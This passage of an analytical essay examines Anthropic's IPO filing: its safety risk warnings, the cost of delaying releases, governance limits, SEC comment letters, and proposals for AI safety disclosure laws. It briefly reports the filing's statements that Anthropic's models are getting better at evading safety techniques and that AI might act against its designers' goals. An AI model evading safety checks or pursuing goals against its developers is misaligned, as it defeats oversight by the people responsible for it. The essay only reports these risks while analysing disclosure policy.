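The company also warns that no single insurer, and possibly not the whole insurance industry, could cover the harm from a catastrophic AI incident. The company could therefore have to pay a very large claim itself, and victims might go unpaid.

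Anthropic added another warning in the November amendment, this one about its Responsible Scaling Policy, the framework it uses to decide which safeguards its models need. Rijo quotes new text in which Anthropic says it "may imminently meet" the policy's definition of "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI". This means its models may soon speed up its research enough to trigger extra safety rules. Anthropic based the warning on internal estimates and expectations for future models that outsiders would not otherwise have seen.

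Rijo judges that Anthropic filed the amendment to update its accounts, not to answer questions from the SEC's staff. If so, Anthropic probably added the warning on its own initiative. In the quoted passage, Anthropic tells investors that the threshold is near, but not what the additional safeguards would cost or how long they might delay a model.

### The cost of delaying a release

Delaying a model for safety reasons can cost far more than testing it, and the lost sales would not appear in a safety budget. *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question* (Sharma, 2026) describes the release process in the filing. Before each release, a group called the Frontier Red Team examines whether the model could help cyberattackers. Anthropic then decides case by case whether to delay the model, restrict access to it or withhold it from general use. A board committee helps oversee safety and security.

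Sharma, who advises standards bodies on AI, suggests that boards ask the finance chief to model a 90-day delay before they approve a launch. Outsiders can do a rough version of this using Anthropic's accounts. The company spent about $17.5 billion in the third quarter and ended it with $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit. That would cover about eight quarters of spending at the same rate with no revenue, and customers would keep paying for the existing models during a delay. Anthropic has since raised about $79 billion from its listing.

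Anthropic's longer-term commitments constrain it more. The company has signed purchase commitments and leases worth about $895.4 billion, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, including about $121.3 billion for Google's cloud. Rijo describes this as spending over the next two decades, which averages roughly $45 billion a year. Anthropic still has to pay if a model is late, so it could comfortably survive one delay but struggle with a long pause.

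Competition may matter more than cash. Mowshowitz interprets Anthropic's central plan as using its models to build better ones, and reports the company's claim that it will lose to its rivals if it fails to do so. A developer that believes this will expect a delay to set it back against its rivals, however much money it has.

Sharma's main concern is who could insist on a delay if the chief executive objected. Under the Responsible Scaling Policy, the chief executive and a designated safety officer make the final decision on whether a risk assessment is adequate. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve if the company relies heavily on the argument that its models add little to the danger from other developers' AI. The trustees have no financial interest in Anthropic, and the trust generally elects most of the board.

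Outside shareholders have little power to enforce these arrangements. To sue over the trust agreement, an investor or group must have held at least 10% of the relevant voting power for a year and must keep it throughout the case. At Anthropic's value after its first day of trading, such a stake could cost as much as $175 billion. Shareholders have other remedies, including a lawsuit under the public benefit corporation law, which has a much lower threshold. But they would have trouble winning a vote on safety disclosure, because a single share controlled by the seven co-founders carries 50.1% of the votes on most matters.

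### Customers and political opponents

Anthropic tells investors that its reputation for safety attracts customers. It also warns that any safety controversy or incident, real or perceived, could significantly damage its business "regardless of fault or frequency" (quoted in Lansing, 2026, *Anthropic Wants To Set The Rules*).

These statements support part of the argument that safety spending is material because it protects sales, and the customer figures add a little more support. About 250 customers each brought in more than $10 million over the previous 12 months, for a total of at least $2.5 billion. If 25 of them left after a safety failure, Anthropic would lose at least $250 million a year in revenue. But neither the warning nor the customer figures connect customers' trust to the safety budget, and that connection is the most doubtful step in the argument.

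Anthropic has also lost business because of its position on safety. In February 2026 President Trump said he had told federal agencies to stop using the company's technology. Anthropic had refused to let the government use its models for every lawful purpose, which would have included mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The Department of War also designated the company a supply-chain risk. A district court largely sided with Anthropic in August, but in September a divided appeals panel upheld the designation, and the company asked the full court to rehear the case. Anthropic warns that customers may delay or decide against purchases whatever the result.

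Anthropic's lobbying carries a similar risk. *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes the company's warning that its views could bring "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action". Anthropic adds that the rules it supports would apply to its own products and could raise its costs or slow its growth.

In a passage about politics, Anthropic says that regulators have used its disclosures to justify closer scrutiny or stricter requirements than "less transparent competitors" face. If that is right, a company that voluntarily publishes its safety spending may be worse off than one that stays silent, because critics could attack its figure as too low but would have no figure from its silent rivals. Developers are therefore less likely to publish a figure voluntarily than under a rule that requires all of them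 to do so.

### How readers have judged the warnings

Nolan calls the risk factors "perhaps the wildest set of risk disclosures ever seen" from a company preparing to go public. Law360's *Anthropic's 'Existential Risks' Warning Sets Stage For AI IPOs* also highlights the existential warning and another that shareholders may find it hard to replace directors and managers.

Mowshowitz thinks the filing plays down the danger. He observes that Anthropic mentions existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, and treats most problems with its models' goals as ordinary engineering matters. In his view, the company wants credit for a grand mission while sounding as much like a normal business as possible. He also thinks the filing understates Anthropic's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. He writes that the company would let outside evaluators work inside it even if no other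 developer did, but would take the other steps in its plan for pacing AI development only if the whole industry did.

Nolan and Mowshowitz judge the filing against different things. Nolan compares Anthropic with other companies going public, and by that standard the warnings are extraordinary. Among the 100 largest companies that Saeri and colleagues studied, only 2% acknowledged that AI might act against its designers' goals. Mowshowitz compares the filing with what Anthropic's own leaders say elsewhere. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%. On the same risk, Anthropic writes in the filing that "concerns have been raised" inside the company and by others, without saying who holds them or how likely they think the outcome is.

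Mowshowitz is right that this wording is mild for a company whose chief executive holds that view. The wording is probably still lawful, and investors can take Amodei's estimate into account because it is public. The complaint about costs is harder to settle. The dispute with the government is strong evidence that Anthropic will sometimes give up revenue for a principle, but it is not evidence of how much the company spends on testing.

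A more sceptical view, which has much to support it, is that the warnings, however stark, do not bind Anthropic to anything. Like other risk factors, they do not commit the company to any spending, and deciding on releases "case by case" leaves it free to release a model that its safety staff would rather hold back. The law requires companies to disclose specific items and forbids misleading statements, so Lansing overstates it in describing the filing as a document in which Anthropic is legally bound to tell the whole truth.

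The sceptical view does not fit the whole filing, though. The charter and the trust agreement, which Anthropic filed with the prospectus, contain legally enforceable terms. Some statements about safety also describe current practice, which investors can test. If Anthropic had released a model before its listing without the Red Team's review, its statement that the review comes before each release would have been false, and buyers could have sued if the point was material. The company could drop the practice next year, but it could not then honestly repeat the statement in its annual report.

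New York City's comptroller, Mark Levine, urged Anthropic to pause its IPO until it had resolved concerns about governance, safety and the pace of development, according to Law360's *NYC Comptroller Urges Anthropic To Ease Risks Before IPO*. His office manages investments for the city's pension funds. Anthropic went ahead with the IPO, and investors bought a record amount of shares.

### What the SEC's letters may show

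SEC staff send a company comment letters with questions about its draft registration statement, and the company replies in writing. The SEC keeps this correspondence confidential until at least 20 business days after the registration statement takes effect. If Anthropic's statement took effect on 18 November, the day before trading began, the SEC could publish the letters from about 17 December.

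They may take longer. *Post-mortem* (McKenna and Usvyatsky, 2026) reports that SpaceX's came out on 13 July 2026, 31 days after its IPO, while those for the design software company Figma took nearly two months in 2025. At Figma's pace, Anthropic's would appear in mid-January 2027.

The SEC staff's letters to SpaceX show how closely it can examine an AI developer. The staff sent four rounds of comments, with 56 in the first. In a recent sample of 50 IPOs, the first round averaged 22 comments and never exceeded 45. McKenna and Usvyatsky connect the staff's comments to changes in SpaceX's risk factors, its description of shareholders' rights and its accounting for equipment. They also discuss whether the company should have given more detail about its AI segment, the topic closest to a breakdown of research spending. They highlight only some of the 56 comments, none of them about AI safety,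 so it is unclear whether the staff asked about it.

The staff also asked SpaceX repeatedly why it did not disclose its monthly active users. No accounting standard defines that measure or safety spending. The staff can therefore press a company for a number they think investors need, even when accounting rules don't require it. However, user numbers are much more obviously connected to revenue, and investors in social networks have long expected to see them.

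SEC staff might have pointed to Anthropic's claim that safety attracts customers and asked how much the company spends on safety, or whether the amount had changed. Anthropic could have answered that the sum was immaterial, that it did not track the cost, or that it would add a sentence to the prospectus. Even if the prospectus stayed the same, the public would learn from the answer whether Anthropic knows how much it spends. Companies can ask the SEC to keep parts of their replies confidential, so the figure itself might be redacted.

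The staff review filings selectively, so if the letters contain no question about safety, that would not mean the staff had decided safety spending was immaterial. They may have focused more on revenue, computing contracts and the unusual voting structure.

Readers can look for clues to the staff's questions before the letters come out. McKenna and Usvyatsky compared SpaceX's confidential draft with its published prospectus and inferred from the changes what the staff had asked. Several of their inferences proved correct when the letters were released. Readers can make the same comparison for Anthropic, whose earlier drafts are now public. It would miss any question that Anthropic answered without changing the text, and a new passage on safety could have been the company's own idea.

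### The reports still to come

Anthropic's first periodic report should be its annual report for 2026, because the amended prospectus already covers the third quarter. The company will probably announce its main results some weeks before it files the full report.

| Document | Expected | What it could add about safety |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SEC comment letters | From about 17 December 2026 | Whether the staff asked about safety, and how Anthropic replied |
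| Annual report for 2026 | By the end of March 2027 | Audited accounts for the full year and updated risk factors |
| First quarterly report | By mid-May 2027 | Material changes to the risk factors |
| Annual report for 2027 | Early 2028 | A split of costs by type, such as pay and depreciation |
| Public benefit statement | At least every two years | Spending, if the board chooses it as a measure of progress |

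The first annual report will be most useful for comparison with the prospectus. Readers can check whether Anthropic still says its models are getting better at evading safety techniques, and whether it has passed the threshold it called imminent in November. They can also look for statements that Anthropic has dropped. A company that stops describing its pre-release reviews may have stopped doing them, or may only have shortened the text.

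SpaceX's first quarterly report suggests that investors are likely to see litigation losses before other safety-related figures. The company filed the report on 4 August, less than eight weeks after listing, and disclosed that it had set aside $354 million for probable litigation losses, according to MLex's *SpaceX, xAI disclose $354 million in accruals for probable litigation losses* (2026). Accounting rules require a company to record such a loss once it is probable and the company can reasonably estimate it. They have no similar rule for the cost of preventing harm. If one of Anthropic's models caused serious damage and the victims sued, investors might therefore see an estimate of the legal bill before they saw what the company had spent on testing the model.

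## Whether the law should require more, and from whom

In its listing, Anthropic published its accounts and warnings but no clear figure for safety spending, and OpenAI still publishes no accounts. Academics, legislators and a stock exchange have proposed rules that would require more developers to report, or require reports to include more about AI. The SEC has instead proposed several cuts to what companies must publish.

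The argument for making large private developers file public reports has four premises:

- These companies affect many people who cannot bargain for information about them.
- Public reports would give those people the information they lack.
- Securities law is the right way to require it.
- The benefits exceed the costs.

### People who cannot bargain

The law professor Jennifer Fan made an early version of this argument in *Regulating Unicorns* (2016), about private companies worth more than $1 billion. She warned that the failure of a very large one could spread through the economy and hurt people who had never invested in it. She proposed limited disclosures for such companies, well short of full public reporting. Elizabeth Pollman's *Private Company Lies* (2020) adds that fraud at these companies can harm their staff and outsiders. Private companies also face less scrutiny from the analysts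 and short sellers who often expose fraud at listed ones.

Both points apply to AI developers. Someone who owns Microsoft shares through a pension fund gains or loses when OpenAI's results change, but has no right to see OpenAI's accounts. A person whose bank is attacked with the help of an AI model may have no contract with the developer.

Critics can point to Cargill and Koch, which are among the largest private companies in the United States and don't publish full accounts either. Lawmakers deal with the harm such companies might do through rules on food, pollution and workplace safety. The comparison is partly fair, but those rules are based on decades of experience with accidents, whereas rules for AI models are new and few. Outsiders therefore depend more on knowing what AI developers do. But they mostly need to know about tests, safeguards and incidents, and they would learn little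 about these from a balance sheet.

### What public reports would add

In *The Deregulation of Private Capital and the Decline of the Public Company* (2017), Elisabeth de Fontenay argues that private companies benefit from information that listed companies have to publish. Investors use listed companies' results and share prices to value private rivals, which publish nothing in return. OpenAI's investors can now study Anthropic's accounts in this way, an advantage Anthropic's shareholders lack because OpenAI's accounts are not public.

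The best objection to this premise is that Alphabet and Meta file everything the SEC requires, yet their reports contain no figure for AI safety spending. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that leaders at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI gave reassuring messages that differed from their companies' conduct. It called stated commitments "an unreliable proxy for actual safety practice". The institute campaigns for stricter AI rules, so its judgement isn't neutral, but the finding counts against the expectation that public reporting will solve the problem, because Google DeepMind has belonged to a reporting company ever since Google bought it.

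Extending today's reporting requirements to OpenAI would reveal its finances but not its safety budget, unless Congress or the SEC also specifically required the company to disclose it. Supporters of the extension can rightly reply that accounts provide a reliable total to compare with any safety figure that emerges, and that executives face lawsuits if they mislead investors.

### Whether securities law is the right instrument

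The SEC already has a public database, rules on auditing, powers to punish false statements and a programme that pays whistleblowers. A new system would take years to build. Congress has also used company reports for purposes beyond investors' returns, as it did with the mine safety disclosures.

The materiality test is poorly suited to harm to the public, since shareholders can't lose more than their shares are worth. The SEC's staff are mainly lawyers and accountants, who could check whether a developer had added up its costs correctly but not whether its tests were any good. Ann Lipton, in *Not Everything Is About Investors* (2020), argues that lawmakers who want companies to inform other groups should say so openly and design the disclosure for those groups. That seems right for safety spending. A separate law could cover both listed and private developers, and nobody would have to prove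 that shareholders cared about the figure.

Others would leave more of the work to private bodies. Gadinis (2026), in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, argues for independent standard-setting and auditing instead of a regulator under White House control. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reports that the three developers are exploring a self-regulatory body modelled on the one that oversees American brokers. Brokers who deal with the public generally must join that body, and the SEC supervises it and must approve most of its rules. An AI body without compulsory membership or a supervisor would be much weaker, because a developer could leave when a rule became expensive to follow.

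### Costs and benefits

The paperwork is cheap for a company of OpenAI's size. A task force on stock market listings reported in 2011 that newly listed companies expected to spend an average of $1.5 million a year on regulatory compliance. OpenAI's costs in 2025 were about $34 billion, so spending even $50 million on compliance would have added only 0.15%.

The larger drawback is that rivals would learn about a company's margins, contracts and plans. SpaceX and Anthropic disclosed all this and still raised record sums, but they chose to list, so their experience doesn't show how much compulsory reporting would harm a company that preferred to stay private. A law could reduce the harm by requiring companies to report only a few totals a year, or by letting a regulator collect detailed figures confidentially and publish only part of them.

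The benefits are harder to estimate, but mining offers useful evidence. Hans Christensen and colleagues (2017) studied the effects of requiring companies to include their mines' safety records in their SEC reports. Citations for safety violations at these mines fell by about 11%, injuries by about 13%, and output per worker by about 1%, relative to mines whose owners did not file such reports. The records were already on a government website, so including them in reports to investors seems to have changed managers' behaviour by making the records more prominent.

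This is the best evidence that a disclosure rule could make AI safer. But mining companies had to report violations and deaths, not safety budgets, and inspectors had already defined and recorded the violations. The study therefore supports a rule on AI incidents more strongly than a rule on spending, and someone would still have to define what counts as an incident.

### The case for requiring less

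The SEC's present leaders judge disclosure rules by investors' interests. On that view, the agency has little reason to make a private company disclose information publicly, because professional investors can ask for whatever they want and refuse to invest if they don't get it. When the SEC (2026) proposed in May 2026 to withdraw its climate disclosure rules, it said that disclosure rules should "avoid the practical effect of dictating corporate behavior". By that standard, a disclosure rule designed to make developers spend more on safety would in effect be AI regulation, and elected legislators should debate it as such.

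Supporters of this view also argue that reporting rules have driven companies away from public markets. The number of companies filing the standard domestic forms fell about 15%, from 6,996 in 2004 to 5,976 in 2024, according to A&O Shearman's *SEC proposes sweeping reforms to public company filer status framework*. As a result, ordinary people have fewer chances to invest in growing businesses. Atkins argues that investors are better protected when more companies list their shares and stay listed, according to CFO Dive. HSF Kramer's *The SEC proposed simplification of filer status* (2026) explains that the SEC expects to lose some information from many companies but gain more from additional companies that choose to register.

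That trade could benefit people who want to know about AI. If lighter rules led OpenAI to list a year earlier, the public would see its accounts a year earlier. But de Fontenay argues that companies stay private mainly because Congress and the SEC have made private money so easy to raise, so lighter rules for listed companies won't lead many of them to list. Her explanation fits the largest AI developers better. SpaceX and Anthropic listed under the existing rules when they wanted more money than private investors were likely to provide, and OpenAI postponed its listing amid doubts about its valuation.

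Critics of mandatory disclosure also argue that required text turns generic, and companies' AI risk factors support this. The criticism applies less to a required spending figure. A company can repeat a sentence about "significant resources" every year, but it would have to update the figure whenever its spending changed. It could still inflate the figure by defining safety too broadly, so a rule would need fixed cost categories.

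### Counting the real owners, or measuring size

In an October 2021 speech called "Going Dark," Allison Herren Lee, then an SEC commissioner, argued that changes to the law had let private companies grow very large without giving investors or the public basic information. She said the SEC should reconsider how it counts holders of record. The 1934 Act lets the SEC define that term, so the agency could count the people behind pooled vehicles without a new law. The SEC put the idea on its agenda but never published a proposal.

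The change would matter most for companies with many small investors. The hypothetical developer described earlier has 340 holders under the current rules, but would have 5,300 if the rules counted the people who invested through its vehicles. A developer funded by 50 large institutions might stay under the limit, depending on whether the new definition also counted the people who put money into those institutions.

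Senator Jack Reed's Private Markets Transparency and Accountability Act, which he introduced in 2022, would have gone further. As well as counting the real owners, it would have required a company to report if it met either of two tests of size:

- Its shares were worth at least $700 million, leaving out those held by insiders and other affiliates.
- It had at least $5 billion in revenue and 5,000 employees.

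OpenAI would easily meet the first test. At its March 2026 valuation of $852 billion, half its shares would be worth about 600 times the limit. Safe Superintelligence, which investors valued at $32 billion in 2025, would probably have to report too, although it has few staff and no product on sale. Only the test based on share value would cover such a developer. Its weakness is that a private company has no market price, so it would depend on the price paid in the last funding round, when some investors may have paid more in return for special rights.

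The bill, which Congress did not pass, would also have covered hundreds of ordinary businesses unrelated to AI, so it was a very broad way to get information about a few developers. The companies would have filed the usual reports, which their auditors and SEC staff check but which have no line for safety spending.

### What the SEC wants to relax

On 5 May, the SEC (2026) proposed letting companies report every six months instead of every quarter. Those that did would file a new Form 10-S in place of Form 10-Q. The idea came from a petition by the Long-Term Stock Exchange, a small US exchange for companies that commit to long-term goals. Its founder, Eric Ries, argues in *LTSE Petition on Quarterly Reporting Reform Advances to SEC Proposal Stage* (2026) that quarterly reports encourage managers to pursue short-term results.

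Investors' groups objected. In *SEC's quarterly reporting retreat meets an investor revolt*, Almazora (2026) reports that the CFA Institute, which represents investment professionals, and two other bodies warned that half-yearly reports would widen information gaps and raise costs. The campaign group Keep It Quarterly (2026) counts more than 200,000 public comments, 99% of them opposed, and says the SEC's chair attributed the comments to a misunderstanding. The volume shows strong opposition, although people who write to a regulator during a campaign aren't a representative sample of investors.

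A report on the first half of 2026 alone would have shown that Anthropic had an operating loss, but not that it had moved from a loss in the first quarter to a profit in the second. Warnings could also arrive later. Meta acknowledged in its first-quarter report that its AI work had introduced vulnerabilities, and under the proposal it could have waited until the summer to disclose this.

Half-yearly reports might still help safety work. A developer with thin margins can turn a quarterly loss into a profit by delaying safety tests or freezing safety hiring. It would have less reason to do this if it reported half as often. Nobody has shown that developers behave this way, so the loss of information is more certain than the benefit.

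On 19 May the SEC proposed simplifying the categories that determine how much a reporting company must disclose. The strictest duties fall on "large accelerated filers". A company would join this group only if the shares held by outside investors had been worth at least $2 billion for two years in a row, according to Skadden's *SEC Proposes Sweeping Overhaul of the Filer Status Framework* (2026). It would also need to have been reporting for 60 months, up from 12, "regardless of its public float" (Morrison Foerster, *SEC Proposes Streamlined Filer Status Categories*). The SEC estimates that about 81% of reporting companies would fall into the category with lighter duties, according to Reed Smith's *SEC proposes major reforms to shelf registration eligibility*.

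SpaceX and Anthropic would be in the lighter category until at least the end of 2031, despite being two of the most valuable companies in the world. They would have more time to file, and their auditors would not have to report on their internal controls, the checks that keep a company's records accurate. A reliable figure for safety spending would depend on those controls, because staff would have to label each computing job by its purpose. Small companies are also allowed to leave risk factors out of their annual reports. If the final rule extended that concession to the whole lighter category, SpaceX and Anthropic could drop these warnings, which are now readers' best source of information about their models. They would probably keep some, because warnings help to protect their forecasts from lawsuits.

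In November the SEC also proposed to let companies disclose less about executives' pay, and for fewer senior officers (Law360's *SEC Finally Issues Proposal To Limit Exec Pay Disclosures*). Pay reports are one of the few places where outsiders can see whether a company ties bonuses to safety.

### Proposals for new content

The SEC's Investor Advisory Committee, which Congress created to give the agency investors' views, recommended new AI disclosures on 4 December 2025. Companies would define what they mean by AI, describe how their boards oversee it, and report separately on its effects on internal operations and on consumers (Digital Policy Alert). According to Crowell & Moring's *Investor Advisory Committee Recommends SEC Disclosure Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence*, the committee was responding to a "lack of consistency" in what companies publish, and its recommendation is neither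 guidance nor a rule.

The recommendation mainly suits companies that use AI, such as a bank that screens loan applications with it. It would require Anthropic to disclose more about how its models carry out its own research, but not how much it spends on safety. Companies would also choose their own definitions of AI, which would make their reports hard to compare.

The Long-Term Stock Exchange has made the proposal closest to a safety audit. Traders Magazine's *Long-Term Stock Exchange Files Proposed AI Safety Standards With The SEC* (2026), a press release of 1 December, describes an annual independent examination and public reporting on companies' AI risk policies and safeguards, but does not mention budgets.

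The Long-Term Stock Exchange has used its listing rules this way before. In 2019 it asked the SEC to approve a rule requiring its listed companies to publish long-term policies (SEC, *Notice of Filing of Proposed Rule Change To Adopt Rule 14.425*). Companies must say which stakeholders they consider important and how executives' pay fits their long-term plans, and the exchange can delist them if they don't comply. But its first two companies, Twilio and Asana, joined only in 2021, about a year after it opened, and both kept their listings on the New York Stock Exchange (Fortune, *Silicon Valley's Long-Term Stock Exchange finally lists its first companies*, 2021).

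No AI developer has to list on an exchange that sets such standards, so the standards would bind only those that volunteered. Exchanges also compete for companies, often by asking less of them. The new Texas Stock Exchange plans to give founders more freedom to hold shares with extra votes, according to Advisor Perspectives' *Texas Stock Exchange Sets IPO Rules to Challenge NYSE and Nasdaq* (2026). A voluntary standard could still be useful if one developer adopted it and customers or investors began asking the others why they had not.

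The AI standards may face a legal challenge too. In December 2024 a federal appeals court voted nine to eight to strike down a Nasdaq rule that asked companies to publish figures on their boards' diversity. The court ruled that an exchange's disclosure rules must relate to the purposes of the 1934 Act, such as preventing fraud and manipulation. The Long-Term Stock Exchange could argue that AI failures threaten investors' money much more directly than a board's make-up does.

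Some members of Congress want to require disclosure without using securities law. *Senators move to force AI companies to disclose more* (Gold, 2026) reported on 24 September that Democrats Chris Coons and Brian Schatz and Republicans Katie Britt and James Lankford were introducing a transparency bill that would have the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer protection agency, enforce disclosure by certain AI companies. In an earlier letter to developers, published by Senator Britt's office, the same senators compared developers' reports on their models to nutrition labels. The FTC's powers don't depend on whether a company has sold shares to the public, so a law of this kind could apply to OpenAI.

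A House bill shows in more detail what FTC rules might require. H.R. 8094, introduced in March 2026, would require developers of models with more than 10 million monthly users to publish their training data sources, known risks and safety test results. The FTC would have a year to write the rules (LegisLetter's *H.R. 8094*). Alston & Bird add that developers would have to disclose the computing power used to train and run each model, and that the bill creates no new penalties.

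The computing requirement comes closer to a spending figure than anything else in these proposals. Readers could combine it with market prices to estimate what a model cost to train. They would still need to know how much computing went to safety tests, which legislators could also require developers to report. Because the threshold depends on the number of users, a developer that kept its most powerful model for its own researchers would not have to report on it. *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026) describes a plan from the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation that addresses part of this problem by making firms disclose how they use AI to develop new models.

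The technology industry has responded fairly warmly. TechNet, a trade group, supports federal transparency rules, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Transparency Requirements Emerge as Congress Crafts Framework*. But Neil Chilson, a former chief technologist at the FTC, thinks companies might be wary of letting the FTC write the rules while it faces accusations of political bias.

California already requires some of this. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed in September 2025, makes large developers publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and a report on each new frontier model, and tell the state about serious incidents. It also forbids them to make materially false or misleading statements about those risks, so the state's attorney general can act against a private developer without showing that it deceived an investor. The law does not require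 developers to disclose how much they spend on safety. *Trust but Verify* (2026), from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, predicts that California's choices in implementing the law will affect AI governance elsewhere.

| Proposal or law | Who is covered | What they publish | Who checks or enforces | Safety spending? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Senator Reed's bill (2022) | Large private companies | Ordinary SEC reports | Auditors and the SEC | No |
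| Investor Advisory Committee (2025) | Reporting companies | Definition of AI, board oversight, effects of AI | The SEC | No |
| Long-Term Stock Exchange standards (2026) | Companies that list there | AI risk policies and safeguards | An independent examiner; the exchange | Not mentioned |
| Four senators' bill (2026) | Certain AI companies | AI disclosures | The FTC | Not mentioned |
| H.R. 8094 (2026) | Developers of models with over 10 million monthly users | Training data, test results, risks, computing power | The FTC | Total computing only |
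| California's law (2025) | Large frontier developers | Risk framework and model reports | The state's attorney general | No |
| A shareholder proposal | One listed company | Whatever the proposal requests | Nobody, unless it asks for an audit | If requested |

### Shareholder proposals

Shareholders could use a proposal to ask a developer for its safety budget. The SEC's Rule 14a-8 lets investors who meet modest ownership tests have a proposal included in the papers a company sends out before its annual meeting. For example, someone who has held $25,000 of shares for a year qualifies, so people who bought Anthropic's shares at its listing could qualify in November 2027, in time for the 2028 meeting.

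Most shareholder proposals are only advisory, but a large minority vote can persuade a board to act. In February 2024 about 37% of the votes cast at Apple, which gives each share one vote, supported a request for a report on its use of AI. At Anthropic, if the founders' special share counted against a proposal, the proposal would get only 49.9% of the vote and fail even if every other vote supported it. Mark Zuckerberg holds about 61% of the votes at Meta, and Google's two founders hold just over half of Alphabet's. Shareholders at these companies cannot pass a proposal that the founders oppose, although a large vote for it may embarrass them.

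Even this route may close. Companies used to ask SEC staff whether they objected to leaving a proposal out. The staff stopped responding to these requests altogether on 14 August 2026, according to *SEC Completes Its Exit from Rule 14a-8 Review* by Keel, May and colleagues. The following month, the agency moved to scrap Rule 14a-8 itself (Beyoud, 2026, *SEC moves to scrap rules on shareholder proxy proposals*). Ballotpedia reports that, according to a representative of Atkins, Atkins believes the rule exceeds the SEC's authority and intrudes on state law.

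As You Sow (2026), a group that files proposals for shareholders, condemned the plan, saying it would end 83 years of federal protection for investors who raise concerns about corporate risk. Without the rule, an investor might have to pay to send papers to every shareholder, unless state law or the company's bylaws offered a cheaper way. State law could be much stricter than the federal rule. Since 2025, Texas, where SpaceX has its headquarters, has let listed companies refuse proposals from anyone who holds less than $1 million of shares or 3% of the votes.

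### The limit on compelled statements

The First Amendment limits what Congress can require companies to say, including about safety. The leading case on how this limit applies to SEC reports is *National Association of Manufacturers v. SEC*, which concerned disclosures about minerals from central Africa.

In 2010 Congress tried to reduce the money that armed groups in the Democratic Republic of the Congo were making from mines. It told the SEC to make companies investigate whether the tin, tantalum, tungsten or gold in their products came from the region. A company that could not rule out a link with the armed groups had to say in its report and on its website that those products had "not been found to be 'DRC conflict free'".

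The federal appeals court in Washington struck down the required description in 2014 and reaffirmed its decision in 2015. Courts generally let the government require "purely factual and uncontroversial" information in advertising, such as the country meat came from. The majority held that this lenient test did not apply to the SEC report, and that the description would fail the test anyway because it made companies accept moral responsibility for a war. One judge dissented and thought the phrase was factual, since the law defined it and companies could add an explanation.

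The ruling left most of the rule in place, so companies still had to investigate their suppliers and file reports. In 2014 the court also rejected the manufacturers' complaint that the SEC had not measured the benefits, because Congress had decided that the rule was worth having. If Congress ordered developers to report their safety spending, the SEC could probably defend the resulting rule on the same ground, but it would have a harder time if it acted on its own.

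A law requiring developers to disclose how much they spend on safety would be more likely to survive a court challenge than one requiring them to say whether their models are safe. If Congress made a developer announce that its model had "not been found to be safe", the statement would closely resemble the one the court struck down. "We spent $300 million on safety" is more factual, but a developer could object that the word "safety" forces it to adopt the government's view of a disputed question. In 2024 another appeals court, the Ninth Circuit, blocked part of a California law that required social media companies to report how they define hate speech and misinformation, partly because it forced them to give opinions on controversial subjects. The Ninth Circuit's rulings would matter a great deal because OpenAI and Anthropic are both based in the area it covers.

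Legislators could reduce the First Amendment risk by requiring developers to report figures for specific activities, such as the pay of staff who work full-time on testing models before release, the computing hours used for those tests, and the fees paid to outside evaluators. A developer could report these figures without endorsing any view of what makes a model safe. The government could then add up the costs, publish a comparison and label the total "safety spending" itself, since the First Amendment does not restrict the government's own speech.
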